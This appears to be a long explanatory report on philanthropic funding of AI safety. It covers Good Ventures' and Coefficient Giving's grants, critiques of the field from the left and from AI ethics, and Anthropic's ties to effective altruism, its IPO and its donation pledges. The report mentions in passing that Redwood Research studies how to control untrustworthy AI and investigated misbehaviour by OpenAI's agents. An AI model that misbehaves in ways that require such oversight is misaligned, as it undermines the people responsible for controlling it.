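LessWrong is the clearest case. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several grants to Lightcone wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that its fans could reasonably consider Lightcone one of their best donation options. Good Ventures stopped funding the field before staff decided whether to renew the funding, and the grantmaker did not know what they would have decided.

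Moskovitz has a good reply to these criticisms. It is his money, he gives away far more of it than most billionaires do, and nothing he did stops anyone else from funding shrimp welfare. He said that his apparent power came from the absence of other donors, and that he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board or see it grow. All of that seems right, but he thereby concedes the critics' main point, that when one donor supplies most of the money, his reluctance to fund something has nearly the same effect as a ban, whether or not he wants it to.

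Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the shortage of donors. He had worked on systems to help other philanthropists give to the same causes, and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him and declined to fund the work. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility. He had felt that a wider group of donors was forming while FTX was giving money away, but no longer felt that after FTX collapsed. Other effective altruists admitted that they had made a related mistake by telling people not to bother earning to give because the movement already had two enormous funders. FTX's collapse left it with one within a year or so.

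The withdrawals may also have affected organisations that never lost a grant. Moskovitz said little about individual decisions because he found that critics used each new detail against him. That was understandable, but it left grantees guessing which subjects were safe. A cautious organisation that gets most of its budget from Good Ventures will avoid anything that might be off limits, including some work that Good Ventures would have funded.

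In the same October 2025 announcement, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures had partly reversed its decision and would again consider grants for research on digital minds. This was good news for the field, but researchers who had changed jobs in the meantime could not easily go back.

### What losing the main funder does to an organisation

A hypothetical AI-safety group has 25 staff and a budget of $5 million a year. Coefficient provides $4 million of this, or 80%, and other donors provide the rest. The group has saved $2.5 million, enough to cover six months of spending, which is prudent for a small charity.

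If Coefficient's grant ends and the group changes nothing, it loses $4 million a year and its savings last seven and a half months. If it halves its spending on the first day, it loses $1.5 million a year and its savings last 20 months. To avoid any cuts, it has to persuade its other donors to give five times as much. To live on what they already give, it has to let 20 of its 25 staff go. A parting grant of $2 million would let it keep everyone for just over 13 months, which might be long enough to find another funder if one exists. Tarbell, at 89%, is more exposed than this invented group.

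Lightcone went through something similar, although Open Philanthropy was only one of its three large funders. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million for Lightcone over two years (Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support*). Lightcone's second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, then collapsed. Open Philanthropy's next round was $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and some exploratory projects (Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*).

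Lightcone cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, according to its appeal for donations, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Good Ventures' decision in 2024 then ruled out renewed funding from Open Philanthropy. That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from Jaan Tallinn. But Tallinn had helped Lightcone pay its settlement with FTX's estate, and in return he would withhold half of Lightcone's future grants until he had recovered $1.29 million. Lightcone roughly estimated that, with two of its three funders gone and half of the third's money withheld, it would get one-sixth of what it used to.

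That calculation wrongly treats the three funders as equally large. Most of the cuts also came in 2023, before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals, and FTX's collapse was a major cause. The 2024 decision removed the most obvious route to recovery. Lightcone survived because two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each and many other people gave smaller sums. Few charities know anyone who can give that much. A later appeal had raised $1.46 million of a $2 million goal, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page.

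In 2026 Moskovitz was reportedly planning to give about $5 million of his own money to Lightcone Commons, a newer project in which evaluators assess applications for funding. His foundation had refused to fund Lightcone, the organisation that runs the project, two years earlier, and Lightcone could not have budgeted for the gift.

### A new name and a search for other donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. A coefficient is a multiplier, and the organisation wanted its name to suggest multiplying other people's giving. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had always hoped to advise more donors and had stayed separate from Good Ventures for that reason. By 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending its founders wanted, as Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* explains, so the organisation now had staff to spare for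 other philanthropists. The withdrawals also made finding other donors more urgent. When he announced them, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

The main practical change was that Coefficient turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can join. A donor who wants to reduce lead poisoning, for instance, can put money into a shared fund and let Coefficient choose the grants. Twelve donors had already committed $125 million to a fund of this kind in 2024. Donors who prefer to choose for themselves can ask for a list of suitable grants. Coefficient invites anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and its team for such donors grew from two people to ten in 2025.

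The search for other donors has gone fairly well, with donors other than Good Ventures giving more than $100 million through Coefficient in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. But most of the outside money up to the renaming went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If Good Ventures pays for about 80% of everything Coefficient does, it must pay for an even larger share of the AI grants. AI safety is therefore the part of the movement that depends most on Moskovitz and Tuna, and the new donors have so far helped it least.

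### The growth of AI grants to $1 billion

In March 2026 Berger wrote that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating strong new organisations takes grantmakers a lot of time. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient approved its largest AI-safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, up from less than $9 million a year over the previous four.

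Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the hurry. It thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, in which case money spent later would come too late. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use their money well. The second reason makes sense even to someone who doubts the first, because a charity needs time to hire many good researchers.

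Fast approval can also let bad grants through. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, so this may have been an easy decision. But two people are enough to approve a typical grant, there is no full public list of grants, and very few independent evaluators assess AI-safety work, so outsiders have little chance of catching a bad grant. Coefficient might fairly answer that slow committees make bad grants too, and that it still turns down many good proposals.

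The growth also makes grantees more dependent. Coefficient's staff encourage the organisations they like to plan bigger budgets, including higher salaries and more computing power. An organisation that triples in size on one donor's money will need three times as much from somebody else if that donor leaves.

Coefficient hopes the new donors will "pick up the baton", but warns that much of the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. Many of the likely donors own shares in AI companies, and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. For a foundation in this position, the number of donors matters less than whether they would all lose money at the same time. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) makes a similar point about Redwood, which investigated misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Redwood's future funding depends partly on what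 investors think AI companies are worth.

Changes in asset prices already affect who gets help. Coefficient sets a minimum amount of good that each dollar of its global health grants must do, and adjusts that minimum as its expected funds rise and fall. In December 2025 it would pay up to about $50 for each year of healthy life saved. In July 2026, expecting more money, it raised the limit to $100. A vaccination programme that saves a year of healthy life for $75 would have come within the limit in July without changing anything it does.

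The July decision also made GiveWell's programmes much more reliant on Coefficient, which had been providing about a quarter of their money. If GiveWell's other donors give what they gave in 2024 and GiveWell spends its whole $1 billion allocation, Coefficient's share will rise to more than three-quarters. GiveWell knows the risk of losing this support, having assumed after the 2023 commitment that it would end in 2025. It protects its own staff by letting Coefficient and Good Ventures cover no more than 20% of its operating expenses. A similar limit would protect AI-safety groups too, but most would first have to find donors to pay the other 80%.

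## The charge from the left and from AI ethics that AI-safety money is misdirected

Coefficient Giving's AI-safety grants are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Many critics on the left and in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, think much of this money should go elsewhere. Their reasons differ. The philosopher Alice Crary objects to how effective altruists measure good. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the beliefs of the people building AI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, thinks talk of distant catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms. Writers for *Jacobin* and *The New Republic* think the money mainly supports the movement's own members and excuses great wealth.

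### Measurement and social structures

*Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021) starts with the movement's tools. Effective altruists often count benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year of life in perfect health, and favour evidence from randomised trials. These tools work well for a single programme with quick effects, such as handing out bed nets, but badly for a long campaign to change a law or an industry, so a funder who relies on them will tend to neglect such campaigns. Critics call this "measurability bias". Crary thinks it also does harm, because it hides the political causes of misery and weakens the movements that might remove them.

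Crary's evidence comes from animal charities. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities on effective altruist principles, gave nine of them one of its top two ratings. Of the eight that dealt with farmed animals, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and only two concentrated on changing the system. The evaluator said it had more confidence in its assessments of short-term welfare work. Donors give a lot of money based on such ratings, and Crary says the ratings pressure other groups to change their missions. This is decent evidence of bias in one field, although some of the six, such as The Humane League, work on a large scale by forcing whole companies to change how they treat animals.

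Effective altruists mostly accept that they are biased toward measurable results, as Crary reports, but reply that they should apply their principles better. On this view, they should fund a political campaign if it does more good than bed nets. The AI-safety grants support this reply, because the movement's donors have paid for government staff, journalists and campaigns for new laws without any trial results. Those grants may be unwise, but a bias toward measurable results did not cause them.

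Crary has a second argument that this reply doesn't address. Drawing on philosophers such as Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, she holds that people can see some values only from within a situation, with a trained moral sensibility. In her view, effective altruists try to judge from no standpoint, and so give up the ability they would need to recognise an injustice. Crary also thinks it is confused to measure political movements the way one measures the effect of a drug, because they try to change what people think they owe one another. On this view there is no single quantity of "most good" to maximise, and adding politics to the calculation would not help.

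Crary's argument depends on a view of ethics that many philosophers reject. It also gives little guidance to a foundation choosing whether to give $10 million to a malaria charity or a tenants' union. The foundation still has to choose even if it refuses to compare them, and the rejected applicant deserves a reason. Crary could answer that the reason should come from judgement instead of a formula. But Coefficient's AI grantmakers already rely heavily on judgement, and other critics complain about that.

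### TESCREAL

Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Part of its work, according to Time, is to investigate the technology industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in poor countries. In 2023 she and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

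- Transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings radically
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the 1990s
- Singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people
- Cosmism, which hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe
- Rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

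In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two explain that they needed a single word because the same people kept turning up in several movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with CEA.

Gebru and Torres's argument, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is partly historical. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' prejudices survive in its descendants, including a preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, then funded the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental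 task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the AGI movement of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". If that is right, a grant for AI safety helps the companies building AGI by making a dangerous project look responsible.

The critics are partly right about the financial ties. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. That is fair if it includes Bankman-Fried's purchase of Anthropic shares, though that was an investment rather than a grant. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a better example of these ties, because the money came with an endorsement on safety.

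The evidence about prejudice is weaker. Torres cites longtermists who have written approvingly of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. Torres also cites *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1985 book Peter Singer co-wrote, which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many people find these views repugnant, and some disabled people have good reason to distrust a movement that admires Singer. But neither the views of prominent members nor the origins of transhumanism establish the purpose of a grant to test AI models.

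The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which concedes that the people the acronym groups together share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. Brennan thinks the dispute is mostly factual, since anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will prioritise it, whatever they think of cosmism.

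Torres answers that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That difference matters enormously for policy, because knowing that a donor belongs to a category that includes both Yudkowsky and Andreessen doesn't help predict whether the donor will fund a ban on AGI or a campaign against one. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, so on this question one of the movement's harshest critics is closer to Yudkowsky than to any AI company.

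Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. An engineer can specify what a program for reading X-rays should do and test whether it does it. Nobody can write a complete test for a system sold as able to do anything, so Gebru and Torres want developers to build tools with defined purposes. Many safety researchers accept the premise, which is why they test for particular dangers such as help with biological weapons. They reject the conclusion because they expect companies to build general systems regardless. If they are right, cutting their funding would remove some of the testing without stopping companies from building the systems. But Gebru and Torres have the better case if safety grants make the systems arrive sooner, as the OpenAI grant may have done.

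### Whether extinction distracts people from present harms

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out AlgorithmWatch's position. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, because the product outweighs every present concern, including human rights. It also considers the 1% falsely precise, since the figure is somebody's opinion and not a measured frequency. It adds that companies find the result convenient, because a hypothetical catastrophe requires nothing of them today. In its view, this way of thinking "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today".

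The criticism of the arithmetic is a fair objection to the more extreme versions of longtermism, but it is weaker against donors who count only people alive now. The movement's main funder set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's health programmes in 2026, which it would not have done if it let extinction override everything else. The claim about companies is also doubtful, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's safety bill, SB 1047.

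As evidence that resources have moved, Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 LessWrong post that put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million. They also read the job advertisements that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted by 29 August 2025 and found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. Both facts are relevant, but they show only where money and staff went. To show that either was redirected, AlgorithmWatch would need evidence of where the money and staff would have gone otherwise.

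A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

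| Study | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on AI's rated capability to cause catastrophe | Effect on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Capability +0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Capability not among the questions | Impact −0.42 and likelihood +0.36 on 10-point scales, neither significant after adjustment |
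| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Impact +0.11 and likelihood +0.07 on 10-point scales, neither significant |

In the first study, people who read about extinction became more worried about immediate harms too, the opposite of distraction. Part of that may be the effect of reading any alarming news about AI, because the control group read none. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 after adjustment for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, but a large effect on readers looks unlikely. In all groups of the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

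Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. A survey participant can also rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister with limited time for AI has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI systems as human, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, expertise and funding.

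*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found the charge "largely unsupported" in politics. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the same year he vetoed the AI-safety bill SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT is a much simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs, and that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk.

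Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptical reader may want a second opinion. The examples show that attention to present harms grew alongside fear of extinction, which is enough to refute the claim that politicians stopped caring about those harms. But attention to them might have grown faster without that fear. An official who spent a month preparing for the summit might otherwise have spent it on biased hiring software.

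Concerns about AI's present harms and about extinction may overlap more than either side's rhetoric implies. AlgorithmWatch suggests that rights violations could erode democracy, and that weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against larger threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. A donor who cared only about extinction would then have a reason to fund some of AlgorithmWatch's work. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists give such slow political dangers far less attention, though they admit the suspected bias needs empirical research.

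### Where the money would have gone

Even if concern about AI safety doesn't reduce concern about other AI harms, AI-safety grants could still take money from AI ethics. That is unlikely for the largest donor, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If it had spent less on AI safety, it would most likely have spent more on its other causes, such as global health and farm animals, or given the money away later.

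The charge of misdirection is more serious when AI-safety grants are compared with malaria programmes. At roughly $5,000 per life saved, the $351 million that Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025 would have saved about 70,000 lives through such programmes, if GiveWell could have found enough of them at that price. Anyone who believes that AI-safety grants achieve nothing should be much angrier about those deaths than about any grant that an AI-ethics group failed to get, though people who believe the grants lower the risk of extinction even slightly may think the money well spent.

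Crowding out is more plausible where an institution has a fixed budget for AI. AlgorithmWatch points to Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling advanced AI with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. A research ministry might well have spent its share on another AI programme. Universities also have a limited number of posts. Gebru said in 2023 that AI researchers could no longer ignore effective altruists, as they once had, because effective altruists had moved to the forefront of the funding. She said they were "preventing me from doing my job". Gebru is hostile to effective altruism, but she is also well placed to notice its effects on the field.

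Other donors have increased their support for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to steer the technology towards the public's interests. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025. So AI ethics has less money, but its funders are different people with their own reasons for giving, and there is little sign that Moskovitz's donations have reduced theirs.

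### A subculture and its money

Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin, is more sympathetic to the movement's founding idea than most critics on the left, and finds the case for bed nets hard to dispute. But he objects that Coefficient now spends far more on long-term risks than on global health, and he argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He says it is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and not neglected, given how highly investors value Anthropic. He adds that safety research often improves the products it is supposed to restrain. Davis concludes that the money mostly supports "a self-selecting, insular subculture" through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

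The point about neglectedness confuses Anthropic's market value with spending to prevent a catastrophe. That value reflects the profits investors expect, and very little of it is safety spending. Davis is right that the field is less neglected than in 2015, when a few dozen people worked on it, so an extra dollar probably achieves less. But his test of tractability is too strict, because a problem can be far from solved and still benefit from more work. If the technical research is stuck, that may be a reason to spend more on policy.

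His point about products is harder to answer, and many effective altruists have made the same criticism. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. A donor can reduce the problem by funding work with less commercial value, such as independent testing, but can't always predict which work that will be.

Giving AI-safety grants to members of a subculture does not by itself make them a safety net, since almost every research grant pays people who already care about the subject, just as cancer charities employ cancer researchers. The spending totals that Davis cites are sorted by cause, so they don't show how many grants went to insiders. Still, a malaria charity can measure whether fewer children are dying, while the people running an AI-safety fellowship may never learn whether it made anyone safer. With so little feedback, and with grantmakers who often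 know the applicants, a useless programme could survive for years. This strengthens the case for outside evaluation and a full public list of grants.

*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in *The New Republic*, makes the broader accusation that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Scharpf, a development economist, calls this "moral laundering". She adds that effective altruists take credit for other people's work, since Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed. She is right about the history, but charity evaluators who use those trials to choose programmes are doing what one would hope donors do with economic research.

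Torres, citing a source at a publicity firm, reports that wealthy backers gave MacAskill a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book while he was telling television audiences that he gave away half his income. These claims are compatible, because a promotion budget isn't income. But $10 million would save about 2,000 lives by GiveWell's estimates, so effective altruists who follow their own principles need strong evidence that the publicity was worth it.

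Claims about why rich people adopt a philosophy are hard to test. Bankman-Fried did gain respectability from his giving. But most technology billionaires feel entitled to their money without effective altruism, and Andreessen, who is also very rich, regards the movement as an enemy. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away billions, which would be a strange thing to do if they wanted to hoard wealth.

The critics have a stronger argument about power. Philanthropy lets a rich person decide which public problems matter, partly at taxpayers' expense. An American in the top tax bracket who deducts a $10 million gift in full saves about $3.5 million in federal income tax, and voters have no say in where the $10 million goes. The same objection applies to gifts to opera houses, but it matters more when a gift pays for staff in the Senate, even if the donor means well.

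### A shared target and opposite policies

Conservatives make some of the same complaints. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column for the right-wing site Townhall, attacks the movement's ethics for harming people. AlgorithmWatch likewise objects that the movement's calculations leave no room for human dignity. Both sides see a small, wealthy group with strange ideas and no mandate from voters, and both suspect that AI companies use safety to gain an advantage.

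Critics place this elite in opposite political camps. In September 2025, Loi and colleagues wrote that longtermism and effective altruism fitted well with the political activity of the Trump administration. A year later, officials in that administration were attacking effective altruism by name.

Their remedies differ even more. AlgorithmWatch wants companies and governments to assess how AI affects people's fundamental rights, and wants affected communities to have a say. Gebru wants narrower systems, and Torres would stop AI research altogether. These critics object that safety funding lets companies escape regulation, while the movement's opponents on the right generally fear that it will slow American companies down with too much regulation. AlgorithmWatch and many AI-safety funders would probably welcome a law requiring outside audits of powerful AI models, but effective accelerationists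 would fight it.

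## Anthropic: shared founders, shareholdings and expected donations

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has closer ties to effective altruism than any other large AI developer. People linked to the movement supplied most of its early funding, and its president is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its founders and many of its employees have said they will give away a large part of their new wealth. Some critics conclude that effective altruists run the company. Many people who work on AI safety worry instead that the movement won't challenge Anthropic because it expects donations from the company's founders and employees.

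### Founders, investors, staff and trustees

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former staff who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, though some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman didn't get on.

Amodei was interested in effective giving before the movement had its name. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, another founder, remembers discussing with him which charities could do the most good, on a car journey they took as doctoral students. In 2010 Amodei explained his donations in a guest post on GiveWell's blog, where he judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". In 2026 a former White House official circulated the line as an example of the company's "insane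 beliefs", according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Health economists make similar comparisons when they decide which treatments to fund, though they rarely state them so bluntly.

Anthropic also has well-documented family ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the team that shapes Claude's personality, was once married to William MacAskill, as Dan Hendrycks points out in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

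Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. The second round raised $580 million in 2022, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, whose bankruptcy estate later sold the shares. His companies supplied about 71% of the first $704 million. That money mattered a great deal at the time, but by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

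Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI-safety community and that many were effective altruists. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, over twice as many as answered the 2024 EA Survey, so effective altruists are very likely a minority there. But it still recruits from the movement. At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked full time since 2019, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, according to his blog.

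Unusually for a technology company, Anthropic also has a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no stake in the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, included Zachary Robinson, who now runs CEA; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy.

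Recent appointments to the trust look quite different. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined later in the year. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule it. So people close to effective altruism had limited power even when they held several of the trust's seats.

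Torres's description of Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" was fair for its early staff and investors but fits the company poorly now. Its large backers include Amazon and Google, and its trustees include a former central banker, though the seven founders still control half the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

### The company's denials

In March 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was no expert on it and didn't identify with the terminology, and added, "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

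Effective altruists on the movement's forum were among the first to object. They thought the answers were not fully candid, since one speaker was married to Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known grantmakers, and the other had been married to one of its founders. Karnofsky had started work at Anthropic two months earlier.

Both women were describing what people believe, and nobody has shown that either was wrong about that. But someone who read only the interview would have badly underestimated the connections. Anthropic, which asks the public to trust it more than its rivals, could easily have listed them. FTX's collapse had by then made the effective altruism label damaging, which is probably enough to explain the reticence.

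Some critics, by contrast, overstate Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the company's newly rich employees include effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight" and some who are merely curious about the movement. Nobody can disprove this charge, because anyone who denies being an effective altruist can be accused of hiding it.

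### The share offering and the pledges

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (IPO), and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

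Three separate promises could turn some of this wealth into donations.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their shares. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as *TechCrunch* reported, the share price would have to reach $124.50 before the board could add more.

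About half of the staff also take part in a donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share a newer employee gives. *TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, and that the company's match would add $53 billion at $95 a share.

The value of all these promises depends on the share price. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. The pledged 80 percent is 192 million shares, worth $15.9 billion at the offering price. If the price fell by half, to $41.50, a founder who kept the pledge in full would give away $8 billion.

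| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Value at $41.50 a share | What obliges anyone to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | $56 billion | Nothing; the founders can withdraw their pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion | The shares are in a subsidiary that Anthropic owns, with no timetable for giving them away |
| Employees' gifts and the company's match | About $66 billion | About $33 billion | Shares already in a charitable account must go to charity, but with no deadline |

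Even after a 50% fall, the founders' pledges alone would be worth more than fifty years of Coefficient Giving's grants at the 2025 rate.

The founders could not sell that much stock quickly without affecting the price. Their pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, over a third more than Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the company's IPO, the largest in history. A charity that had to sell a large block for cash would probably get less than the table implies.

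### Which promises bind, and who will benefit

The Anthropic founders' pledges are the largest promise of donations, but also the weakest. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. None of this shows that they're insincere. Dario Amodei was giving money away long before he was rich, and he wrote in January 2026 that concentrated wealth could "break society". But a charity that borrowed money or hired staff because of these pledges would be taking a serious risk.

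The Public Benefit Fund binds the company more than the pledges bind the founders, because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. But Anthropic still owns the subsidiary that holds them, and has said it will explain the fund's governance later. It says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political donations.

Employees often give through donor-advised funds, the same kind of account that made some of Horizon's donors hard to identify. A donor can't take the money back, but may leave it in the account for decades. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

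The founders also lose very little control by giving shares away. A single special share gives the seven of them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, whatever else they own. According to Sataua, a founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the IPO. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still have a say. This will reassure people who want the founders to stay in charge, but it will concern those worried about conflicts of interest, because the same seven people could both control an AI company and be among the biggest donors to the groups that examine it.

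In September 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that AI wealth was about to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan notes that this was a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. By late November only Anthropic had done so. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports similar estimates of at least $37 billion a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe and about $30 billion from *Forbes*.

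Whether Berger's figure is realistic depends mostly on how fast donors give. At the offering price, the three Anthropic promises are worth about $248 billion. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI owns a stake worth about $130 billion, for a total of $378 billion. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, charities would get about $38 billion a year, close to Berger's figure. If they gave 5%, charities would get about $19 billion. The law requires American private foundations to give away roughly 5% a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds.

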